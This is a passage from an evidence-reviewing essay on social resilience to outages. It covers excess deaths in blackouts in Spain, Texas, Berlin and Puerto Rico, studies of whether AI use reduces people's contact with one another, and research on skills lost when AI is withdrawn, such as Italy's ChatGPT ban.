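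Anderson and Bell studied the city's death records for that month. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports their findings that about 90 more people died than expected, a rise of 28%, and that people aged 65 to 74 were most at risk. Accidental deaths in the city rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, according to Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Anderson and Bell suggested that vulnerable people had to climb stairs and walk further, that ambulances took longer to come, and that pharmacies were shut. These possible causes fit the timing. The death records don't show who had a neighbour checking on them.

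### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On 28 April 2025, just before 12:33 pm Spanish time, generators in southern Spain began to cut out, and within 30 seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had lost almost all their electricity. Trains and metros stopped where they were, and rescuers evacuated about 35,000 passengers. Traffic lights went off, so police directed cars by hand. Internet traffic fell to 17% of normal. Most businesses and shops in Madrid closed, and the banks could not operate. In Portugal, card payments failed, pharmacies and supermarkets couldn't work normally, and people rushed to buy water, batteries and radios. Hospitals switched to their own generators and mostly kept running.

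Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected parts of northern Spain and Andalusia at around five in the afternoon. Most of the peninsula had power again after about ten hours, but some places had none until the next morning.

Reporters in Madrid described confusion and fear, but also an almost festive mood in some streets and on café terraces. These accounts can't show what share of elderly people had a neighbour check on them that afternoon.

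Officials linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Three members of one family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty generator. The victim in Portugal, a 77-year-old woman, depended on a ventilator at home, and its battery ran out before an ambulance reached her. If the phone had worked, a friend at her bedside could have called for help sooner, but the woman needed a spare battery.

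Konstantinoudis and Riou looked for less obvious deaths by using records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died that week without a blackout. They found no clear change in Spain or Portugal on the day of the blackout. Over three days, Spain had 167 more deaths than expected, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for 98 of them. They think this pattern fits disruption to outpatient care, home nursing and care homes, though they had no data on causes of death. For Portugal, they estimated six extra deaths over the same three days, which is indistinguishable from zero.

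Over a full week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72 extra deaths, with a range from 202 fewer than expected to 319 more. Some of those who died may have been so frail that the blackout brought their deaths forward by only a few days. A short rise in deaths is also harder to detect over a longer period.

Using Spain's official mortality monitor, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) got a similar but less certain result in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. They estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Eleven of the 162 comparison days, taken from the same time of year in 2025 and five earlier years, had a higher three-day excess. In their data, unlike in the first study, the biggest rise was among people aged 65 to 84, not among the very oldest. The blackout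 probably killed more people than the official count, but the evidence is too weak to say how many more, or who they were.

For a few days, civil registries couldn't send death notifications to the monitor. This didn't affect the final figures, but anyone using the monitor to find where people were dying during the emergency would have had to wait. The same could happen to services that rely on AI to detect problems.

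### Texas in February 2021

Texas had a longer and much colder blackout in February 2021. A winter storm froze gas wells and power stations just as people were turning up their heating. Early on 15 February, the grid operator began cutting power to some districts to prevent the whole system from collapsing. It had planned to rotate the cuts, but the shortage was so severe that many districts stayed dark for days, while others never lost power. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of Texans reported losing power at some point that week, for 42 hours on average. About half lost running water.

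Some of the inequality was an unintended result of how the circuits were laid out. Utilities tried to spare circuits serving hospitals and other essential buildings, so ordinary homes on those circuits also stayed warm. Researchers who compared nighttime satellite images of the state reported that districts with a high share of minority residents were about four times as likely to lose power as mostly white ones, regardless of income.

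The state health department counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning after trying to heat their homes with generators, grills or cars. BuzzFeed News compared the number of deaths that week with the number expected and put the toll at about 700. The state counted a death only if a doctor or medical examiner linked it to the storm, and they can easily miss that link when someone has a heart attack in a cold house.

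Reporters found many people helping others. Those with power took in neighbours without it, and a furniture dealer in Houston opened his shops as shelters. The patchy cuts made this easier, because there was often a warm house a few streets away. But these reports don't show how many people went without help, since news stories rarely cover them.

### South-west Berlin in January 2026

At 05:44 on Saturday 3 January 2026, a fire set by arsonists on a cable bridge began to cut off power to the south-west of Berlin. The weather was freezing and remained so. The blackout affected about 45,400 households, according to figures the grid operator gave the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. More than 100,000 people lived in those households.

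Power returned in stages, according to Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt* (2026), the district authority's review of its own response. About 7,000 households in Lichterfelde had power again by 3:30 on Sunday morning, and about 8,000 more by Sunday evening. The last 27,000 waited until about 2:10 on Wednesday afternoon, more than 104 hours after the first cables failed.

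The blackout took out landlines, mobile phones and the internet across the area. After about 48 hours, mobile masts set up along the edge let people make emergency calls again, but only where the signal reached. Some 12,000 homes lost their district heating. *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), the report of an expert commission appointed by the mayor, found that gas or hot water for heating still reached almost every building. The buildings lacked only a spark to light the boiler, or 20 to 30 watts to run a pump, and few households had prepared a way of supplying either. About 95% of Berlin's solar installations can't run independently of the grid, so they are no use in a power cut.

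Officials lost much of the first day because they expected the power back by Saturday evening. They learned only at about half past three that afternoon that most of the area would be without it for days. The district's telephone helpline opened on Sunday morning, but it was of little use to people without a phone. On Monday its staff began handing out leaflets. Late that afternoon, some 58 hours after the power failed, they began checking on individuals.

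Institutions got help first. All the hospitals had mains or backup power by early Sunday, and 64 of the 74 care facilities did by nine on Monday morning. Firefighters and the Federal Agency for Technical Relief (THW), a government body staffed mostly by volunteers, brought in generators. More than 550 THW volunteers from 27 local branches took part, according to the German disaster-preparedness organisation DKKV (2026). Every care facility is supposed to have emergency plans agreed with the authorities, but the district judged that most had prepared too little.

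People receiving care at home were much harder for officials to find. The district didn't know how many there were, even though some depended on ventilators or dialysis, and Broemme and colleagues note that the city had no database of vulnerable residents. Doorbells and stairwell lights had also failed, so getting to someone's flat could be difficult. The area had 2,760 residents over 85, and the district has the highest average age in Berlin. Home-care services knew where their own patients lived. The district authority reports that these services looked after their patients very well, although the blackout had also hit some of the services.

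Able-bodied people could leave the dark area more easily. It was at most three kilometres wide from north to south, so most could walk or drive to an open shop or pharmacy. Care workers told researchers that many residents had gone to stay in hotels or with friends and relatives. Hotels offered rooms to blackout victims for €70, and on Monday evening the authorities agreed to cover the whole cost. The district is somewhat better off than most of Berlin, which must also have helped.

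The best evidence on voluntary help comes from *Civil society action and operational disaster management* (Bock, Dittmer and Windsheimer-Kolla, 2026). The researchers visited nine aid centres between Monday and Wednesday, while the power was still out, and found five open. They interviewed people running services at a church, a cultural centre, a day centre for people with mental illness, a political party's local branch and an emergency shelter. Most of these places had been open since the weekend, offering warm rooms, hot drinks, phone charging and company. Some had so much donated food that they had to refuse more.

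These existing groups mostly used the volunteers, kitchens and committees they already had. New groups had formed to fill gaps after Germany's 2021 floods, but Bock and colleagues found none forming this time and concluded that the existing organisations had been enough. That may be right, but most of the centres they visited were outside the blackout area, and all but the official shelter would have struggled to operate inside it because they lacked backup power. The helpers had working phones and warm buildings, but in a citywide blackout they would have been looking after themselves. For the same reason, Broemme and colleagues warn against treating the January blackout, which affected about 3% of Berliners, as a model for a bigger crisis.

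Bock and colleagues also heard that neighbours who had barely spoken before were getting to know each other, and that some had become friends. If so, people can form ties during an emergency, which counts a little against the claim that a society without existing ties would be helpless. But the researchers heard this from people at the aid centres, so they would have missed anyone who stayed in a cold flat because they knew nobody. They also report that some residents were frightened of the dark and even of neighbours walking around with torches.

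News coverage left a worse impression. DW's *Berlin blackouts cast light on infrastructure in Germany* (2026) describes television bulletins that repeatedly showed a man shouting at the mayor about conditions in a shelter. But the district authority reports that most of the public feedback it received was positive. Both accounts may be selective, because television favours confrontation and the authority was reviewing its own performance.

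Broemme and colleagues state that nobody was physically harmed, but officials could count only the injuries they knew to link to the blackout. In Spain, too, officials knew of only a handful of deaths. The affected population was also too small for death statistics to show whether the blackout killed anyone. Among 100,000 people, about a dozen would ordinarily die in four days. Even a rise as large as New York's in 2003 would add only three or four deaths, which is within the normal variation due to chance.

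Berlin's electricity is unusually reliable. The average household there spent 8.6 minutes without power in 2024, compared with 11.7 minutes across Germany. Broemme and colleagues found that residents' own preparations for a long blackout were inadequate. This is consistent with the idea that reliable systems leave people out of practice, but it doesn't test that idea, because nobody has compared Berliners with similar people whose power fails more often.

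### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left the whole island without electricity. Restoring power to everyone took about eleven months. A household survey led by Harvard researchers found that by the end of December the average home had spent 84 days without power, 68 without running water and 41 without mobile coverage. The storm also damaged buildings, roads and hospitals, so the blackout's effects cannot be completely separated from the hurricane's.

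For almost a year after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's official death toll was 64. A Harvard team surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and recorded 38 deaths after the storm. They used these to calculate a death rate for the island and compared it with the rate for the same months of 2016. They estimated that 4,645 more people than usual had died by the end of 2017. Because the sample included so few deaths, the true figure could have been anywhere between about 800 and 8,500. News stories mostly quoted 4,645 without the range.

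Researchers who used the island's death registrations for the same months put the toll at about 1,100. George Washington University, commissioned by the government, also used official records, but it counted deaths through February 2018 and allowed for the many people who had left the island, since fewer residents should mean fewer deaths. Its estimate was 2,975, with a range of roughly 2,700 to 3,300, and the government adopted it as the official toll. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and treat migration differently. The university's figure is the most useful of the three because it covers the longest period and doesn't depend on a small sample.

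Many people died long after the storm had passed. The Harvard survey's respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. They described people who couldn't get medicines, power breathing machines, or get past blocked roads to a doctor. The George Washington researchers found that people in the poorest municipalities had a 45% higher risk of dying than usual, and that their risk was still high when the study ended, though it had fallen sooner in richer places.

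Residents also set up mutual-aid centres, known as *centros de apoyo mutuo*, in towns such as Caguas. These began mainly as community kitchens and went on to clear roads, reopen abandoned buildings and run clinics. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, a long-standing community organisation, Casa Pueblo, had solar panels that worked when the grid didn't. People went there to charge phones and run medical equipment, and the organisation handed out thousands of solar lamps.

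Many of the founders of these centres already knew one another from earlier campaigns, much as the fishers in Chile had built up their contacts by arguing about fishing. Researchers' interviews and visits provide good evidence that the centres fed people, kept them company and lasted for months when many charities had left. It is unknown whether fewer people died near them. A simple comparison of deaths might even make the centres look harmful, because people usually set them up where the state's help was slowest to arrive.

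### Do ties explain who coped?

The table lists estimated extra deaths for blackouts where researchers or journalists have made a usable estimate. The rates per million residents are rough, and the estimates cover different periods.

| Blackout | Longest wait for power | Estimated extra deaths | Per million residents | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Under a day | 167 | 4 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
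| New York City, 2003 | 29 hours | 90 | 11 | Anderson and Bell |
| Texas, 2021 | About four days | 700 | 24 | BuzzFeed News |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About eleven months | 2,975 | 900 | George Washington University |

The death rate rises with the length of the blackout, but the two longest blackouts also came with a deadly freeze and a hurricane, so weather accounts for some of the apparent effect of duration. Results vary even within the Tokyo area. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that found an 11% rise in deaths in the three days after a typhoon blacked out parts of Tokyo in 2019, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that outages in the Tokyo area had little effect on deaths.

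Wealth seems to matter more in longer blackouts. Konstantinoudis and Riou compared regions of Spain and Portugal and found no clear link between income and extra deaths, but their regions are large and contain both rich and poor people, which could hide a link. In Puerto Rico, the poorest places fared worst and for longest. One likely reason is that money can buy a generator or a flight to Florida during a long blackout, while rich and poor alike can be stuck in a lift in the first hour.

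The clearest evidence on equipment comes from Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. All of them went through the storm, but only some lost power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of the homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within a week than residents of the homes that kept it. Residents had staff around them day and night, but the presence of other people can't replace a working machine for someone who needs cool air or oxygen.

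None of these studies recorded whether people knew their neighbours, so they provide no direct evidence on whether social ties helped. On the available evidence, duration, weather and equipment explain deaths better than ties do. Ties may have affected other outcomes, such as how soon people learned what was happening or found a warm place to sleep. Testing this would require a survey of people's ties before a blackout, like the one in Iwanuma before the tsunami, and the exact time each street got its power back. Spain has no official record of those times below the national level. Berlin's grid operator knows roughly which households waited 22 hours and which waited 104, and the district's residents are similar enough to usefully compare who needed rescuing, though not who died.

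Most of what killed people in blackouts would not happen in an AI outage, because heating, lifts and ventilators would still work. The danger that remains is interrupted care, such as a missed nursing visit or a prescription that nobody can fill. In Berlin, home-care workers kept up their visits in the blacked-out area for four days without phones. It would be worth finding out whether they worked from memory, paper lists or a computer elsewhere in the city, because a care company that had handed its rounds to an AI agent might have only the computer.

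## Whether people who use AI turn to each other less

A woman who has just moved house wants to know which bin the council empties this week. If she asks her phone, she gets the answer faster but doesn't meet her neighbour. If she knocks next door, she gets the answer and also learns that her neighbour is called Ray and is usually in during the day. He may later ask her to take in a parcel, and by winter either of them could knock about something serious without feeling awkward.

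Displacement means using a machine in place of contact with other people. It can happen even when people like their neighbours. No single question put to a machine instead of a person matters on its own, but a tie can fade if nobody has a reason to call.

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* that someone who asks a colleague for help has to admit to not knowing something, takes up the colleague's time and may feel in their debt. People who ask a chatbot avoid all of this. But owing someone a favour is also a reason to stay in touch, and after a flood people help each other partly because they expect the same in return.

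Asking a chatbot instead of a person weakens a relationship only if asking the person would have helped it. Someone who interrupts a busy colleague six times a day may be straining the relationship, and Chow and colleagues note that constant requests can exhaust the people who receive them. If a chatbot answers the trivial questions, the colleague may have more patience for the rest.

AI could also bring people together. It can save them time, and they may spend some of it with each other. It can make people more useful to consult. For instance, a technician who once needed a day to find an answer might now find it in ten minutes. People who work with software all day may also miss company and seek it out. Chow and colleagues cite research in which employees who often used AI were lonelier, slept worse and drank more, but also felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more.

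To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to give AI to some people and withhold it from others like them, then count how often each group turned to other people. Few have done this, and most have asked people what they have noticed or what they think they would do.

### Students and engineers who ask a chatbot first

Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025). Thirteen said that the help students gave each other now often came from a chatbot. One of them had chosen not to use AI, but when she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another student used to put her classmates' questions into ChatGPT and send back the answers. They thanked her warmly, though she felt she had done nothing.

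Displacement can therefore affect people who avoid AI, because it changes how their friends respond to requests for help. A third student said that anyone who admitted to struggling would probably be told to just ask ChatGPT. Hou and colleagues think people who get this reply may be less willing to ask for help again.

Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their student community, such as greater isolation. One said that every class used to have a busy group on the messaging platform Discord where people asked about homework, but that hardly anyone posted in the new ones. A fourth-year student who sat on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students. Some were aware of what they were giving up. One student found it more comforting to get help from a friend who was suffering through the same assignment, but said that he and his friends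 no longer asked each other for help when ChatGPT could solve the problem.

Seventeen students are too few to show how common any of this is, and Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal. The pandemic may also explain some of the change. The older students started university around that time, when many classes were online, so their Discord groups may have been unusually busy. The interviews are better evidence of how displacement happens than of how much of it occurs.

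Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Many now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. One said they depended on their team 80% less because of Claude, but still talked to people about the remaining 20%, which they called crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but said the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

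About half reported no change in how their teams worked together. This could fit with the other answers if people are asking more questions in total. One employee who sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude also said they asked far more than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty questions, forty of them to Claude, they still ask colleagues ten.

The answers were not anonymous, and the staff were describing their employer's product, so they had some reason to sound positive. Their complaints are therefore more believable than their praise. They also used AI far more than most people do, and their work has changed again since then. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an interview with Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Fung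 said the work had started to feel lonely because everyone was working so much with their agents.

Fung's team responded by holding hackathons (events where people build something together in a short time) and lunches where colleagues program in pairs. She thought both worked, and said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. So an organisation can notice that contact has dropped and replace it. But that takes a manager who can schedule such events, and neighbours don't have one.

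The largest survey on the subject, which is also one of the weakest, was run by MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that MyIQ surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions. Of those who regularly use AI, 74% said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some 59% said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often, 48% said spontaneous conversations had become rarer, and 46% said they knew less about how their colleagues think.

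MyIQ has a commercial interest in the idea that people rely too much on machines to think for them. Its study had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of how they used to work. People might have fewer spontaneous conversations for reasons other than AI, such as colleagues working from home. The 74% figure is plausible, because people need only have taken some of their questions to AI instead, but it doesn't show how many they still ask colleagues. MyIQ warned that its findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

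### Experiments with office workers

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI leads people to turn to colleagues less, in an online experiment with 248 US office workers. Each person read about ten scenarios involving a presentation due the same day. In most, they had used an AI assistant for part of the work, and in the others they had worked without AI. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a named colleague.

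When AI had helped, people were less inclined to turn to the colleague, by 0.24 points on average. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, followed by checking a draft, at 0.26. It was smaller for looking up information and for getting reassurance about their own judgement, and both of those drops could be due to chance. The small drop for looking up information is surprising, since people so often use chatbots for it, but it was also the task for which they least wanted a colleague's help to begin with. One participant wrote that asking coworkers about facts doesn't change the outcome much.

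Brainstorming may matter more than the time people spend on it suggests. Someone who looks up a date knows when they have found it, but it is hard to tell whether a list of ideas is good enough. A polished list from a chatbot can therefore lead people to stop looking too soon. One participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. People who stop asking their colleagues for ideas also stop finding out how those colleagues think, one of the losses MyIQ's respondents reported.

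It made no detectable difference whether AI had assisted with the task or done all of it. But people were 0.31 points more willing to ask for help in the half of the AI scenarios where colleagues could see the conversation with the AI in a shared workspace than in those where it was private. Together, these figures imply that private use of AI lowered people's willingness to ask by about 0.4 points, and shared use by less than 0.1. Participants said that a shared conversation saved them from explaining the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried. Most people still use AI privately at work.

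These are small shifts on a five-point scale, and people still leaned towards asking, with an average of 3.62 even for the least popular task, looking things up. The scenarios were also imaginary. Each participant rated scenarios both with and without AI, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Chow and colleagues chose people who used AI several times a week and did not distrust it, so the results may not hold for people who are warier of it.

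In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss and colleagues report a trial with 316 employees of a European technology services firm, all doing their real jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the firm's 42 teams either to use an AI assistant that drew on the company's own knowledge or to work as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant were significantly more central in the firm's networks, meaning they had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often. Technical specialists became more sought after for their knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had a larger increase in completed projects.

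The results of both experiments can be true, because Chow and colleagues asked about a single task while the trial covered three months of work. If AI lets people take on more projects, they can ask colleagues fewer questions about each project but more overall. For example, a salesperson who handles ten projects and asks colleagues three questions about each asks 30 questions. If AI lets her handle 14 projects and she asks an average of two and a half questions about each, she asks 35.

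The increase may not last, though. When only some teams in a firm have a new assistant, people may seek out its users because they have it, and that reason would disappear once everyone had it. The cause of the increase is also less certain than the increase itself. The paper suggests that AI frees up time for collaboration, while another version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, suggests that AI makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator.

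Even if AI leads people to consult each other more, employers may decide that they need fewer people working together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day on a real problem from their business unit, alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Every pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it.

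AI also did part of the second person's job. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but people who used AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. They also reported more positive emotions. The experiment measured only a day's output and mood, so it can't show whether the pairs stayed in touch afterwards. But two people from different departments who solve a problem together form something close to a bridging tie, and managers who learn that one person with AI does as well as two without it have a reason not to pair them.

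A forthcoming trial should show more directly whether AI changes how often people talk to each other. In *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) registered a plan to hire 330 freelancers, some working alone and some in pairs, with or without AI. They will log each time a worker consults a teammate or supervisor, at what stage, and what about. The study is due to end in February 2027 and will cover only people who have met through a single job.

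### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some people use apps such as Replika and Character.AI to talk to a simulated friend or partner, which could displace their closest relationships. In trials that assigned people to particular kinds of chatbot use, researchers found little or no effect on loneliness. But among people who chose how much to use chatbots, the heaviest users tend to be worse off.

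*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type to a chatbot or talk to one with either a neutral or an engaging voice, and also varied whether conversations were personal. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four, whichever version they had.

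That last result comes from a randomised experiment, but the experiment did not randomise how much people chatted, so it doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. A lonely person might chat more because they are lonely, or someone going through a divorce might both chat more and see fewer friends. The trial randomised only the kind of chatbot use, so it also can't show what would have happened to people who used no chatbot.

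In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked daily screenshots to make sure they did. Among the 155 who finished, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, satisfaction with social life or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

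The Replika group differed in one way. After one week and after two, they were more likely than the word-game players to say that they wanted someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. By the third week, the groups no longer differed. If Replika had been satisfying a need for company, we would expect its users to want company less. Perhaps talking to Replika reminded people of what they were missing, but the result may also be due to chance, since the researchers ran many comparisons.

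Ten minutes a day for three weeks adds up to three and a half hours, which is little time to take away from friends. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. It does suggest that light use of a companion chatbot won't quickly damage most people's relationships. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term. These short-term findings don't show whether years of heavy use would do harm, and researchers could not ethically assign people to such use to find out.

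Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, so their study can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People who had increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and steadier measure of how connected people felt, those who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

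If both results are true, lonely people could get into a spiral, turning to a chatbot for company and becoming lonelier as they use it. But each half of the spiral appears on a different measure. The broader measure is probably more reliable, and it supports the simpler explanation that isolated people seek out chatbots. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

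Any harm may fall mainly on people who already had few friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it. But slightly more than half described a chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. If people understate their use of AI for companionship this much, surveys that ask why they use AI will undercount it.

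People who used Character.AI more intensively reported slightly better well-being overall. But among those with small circles of friends and family, intensive use was associated with worse well-being, especially if they used it for companionship. People who shared more sensitive information with their chatbots also reported worse well-being, whereas people who confide in another person usually feel better. The researchers suspect a vicious circle, but because the survey measured use and well-being at the same time, the results could also mean only that people turn to chatbots when they feel bad.

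Whether heavy chatbot use leads to having fewer friends or the reverse, heavy users with few friends would have few people to confide in instead if their chatbot stopped working. They would also be hard to find in an emergency that can't be seen from the street, like the Chicago heatwave.

### Broadband and ties before AI

Social life was changing long before chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano note that loneliness and isolation rose to alarming levels over the past two decades, and that people now spend more time interacting online than in person. Simply comparing social life before and after ChatGPT can mislead, because part of any decline would have happened anyway. Remote work also complicates the comparison for offices, and the pandemic complicates it for universities.

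Home broadband is a useful precedent because researchers found a way to separate its effect from other changes. In Britain, most homes got broadband through the telephone network, and those with longer lines from the local exchange got slower connections. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites decades earlier for telephone calls, so two similar households could get very different speeds for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were.

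Geraci and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, combined this information with surveys that had questioned the same people over many years. As broadband spread, people with faster connections cut back on associations, volunteering and political activity compared with people on slower ones. Geraci and colleagues found no comparable decline in contact with friends and family.

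Broadband therefore seems to have weakened bridging ties more than bonding ties. This matters in disasters because someone who has stopped going to choir is less likely to know a person across town with a generator. If AI has the same effect, people could lose much of the help they might need in a crisis without feeling lonelier, and studies of chatbots and loneliness would not show this loss.

AI might not have the same effect as broadband, however. Fast internet gave people something else to do with their evenings, whereas a chatbot often answers a question in seconds and may leave them with more time. An agent could even help the associations that broadband hurt. Many people give up running a club because they are tired of chasing others to fill the rota, and they might carry on if an agent did the chasing. But people might find it easier to say no to an agent than to a friend.

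The AI studies described here mostly concern chatbots and assistants that answer questions or provide company. They don't test agents that deal with other people on someone's behalf, the use that matters most for the claim. None was designed to measure ties between neighbours or between residents and officials. Those ties grow slowly, and the longest study lasted a year.

Repeating the broadband study for AI would be difficult. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot wherever they live, so nothing separates similar households the way the length of their telephone lines did. Researchers could compare people who pay for agents with people who don't, but those who pay are likely to be richer and busier. They could instead give agents to a random half of a few hundred volunteer groups and let the rest keep using phone lists. After a year or two, they could ask members whom they would ring in an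 emergency and whether they have that person's number.

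## What people can still do when AI is taken away

In an outage, a town whose residents hardly know each other could still manage if its carers, pharmacists and clerks remembered how to do their jobs by hand. People worried about losing such skills long before chatbots existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that the more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the people left in charge of it.

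Designers automate every task they can specify, which in practice leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who controls a process every day can move it to a new level in a few smooth steps, but one who has only watched for years tends to overshoot and then correct, and can't easily tell whether the readings show a fault or his own clumsiness. He also needs more skill than on a normal day, because he takes over when something has gone wrong.

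He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the imaginary town, a coordinator who hasn't planned a care round for three years would have to plan Tuesday's without knowing who went into hospital on Monday.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard, because even well-motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too big to handle, which engineers would now call silent failure. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

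When Lisanne Bainbridge wrote "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, most operators had learned the work by hand before it was automated. She suspected that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She also thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be there on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

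Bainbridge offered little data, and some of the operators she described had only seconds to react, whereas a clerk who loses an AI assistant usually has hours. Researchers have since been able to measure the work of people who lost access to AI through a ban, some software crashes and several experiments.

### Lost speed, lost skill and skill never learned

A person's output can fall for three reasons when AI is taken away. They may have lost only speed, like a bookkeeper who can still add up a column of figures but takes longer. They may have lost a skill through lack of practice. Or they may never have learned the skill, because they had AI from the start of the job.

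When an AI system fails, extra workers or a little more time make up for lost speed, and people can often regain a lost skill with practice. Someone who never learned the job needs a teacher, who is hard to find during an outage.

Asking people how much they rely on AI doesn't show how well they would work without it. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Most described what the researchers call functional dependence, meaning the tool had become part of their routine because it saved time. Many turned to it before documentation or colleagues, but they still checked what it produced. These answers suggest that losing the tool would at worst slow them down, but the survey couldn't show whether they would still write good software, and people may be poor judges of that.

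### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked users there until 28 April. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could use GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, to compare them with programmers in Italy.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to developers in the other two countries. Output dropped by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

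Output was about 8% below normal in the first week of the ban, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% below in the fourth, so there is no clear sign that people adapted. It returned to its old level once the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues say that novices had not fully recovered four weeks later, but they also report that no group differed significantly from its pre-ban level by then, so the novices' apparent setback may be noise.

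A second study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found nearly the opposite. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. Overall output didn't change. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This gain then shrank. Experienced developers closed slightly fewer of the bug reports and requests on their projects.

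It is unsettled how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT, which often wrote faulty code in 2023, had been slowing beginners down because they couldn't spot its mistakes. It may also have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues reply that four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own estimates show the largest fall in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found beginners doing better, so the length of the study can't explain the whole disagreement. The two teams also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. One counted everything a user did in a week, and the other recorded only whether they did anything on a given day. They also disagree about whether rival chatbots were available in Italy at the time.

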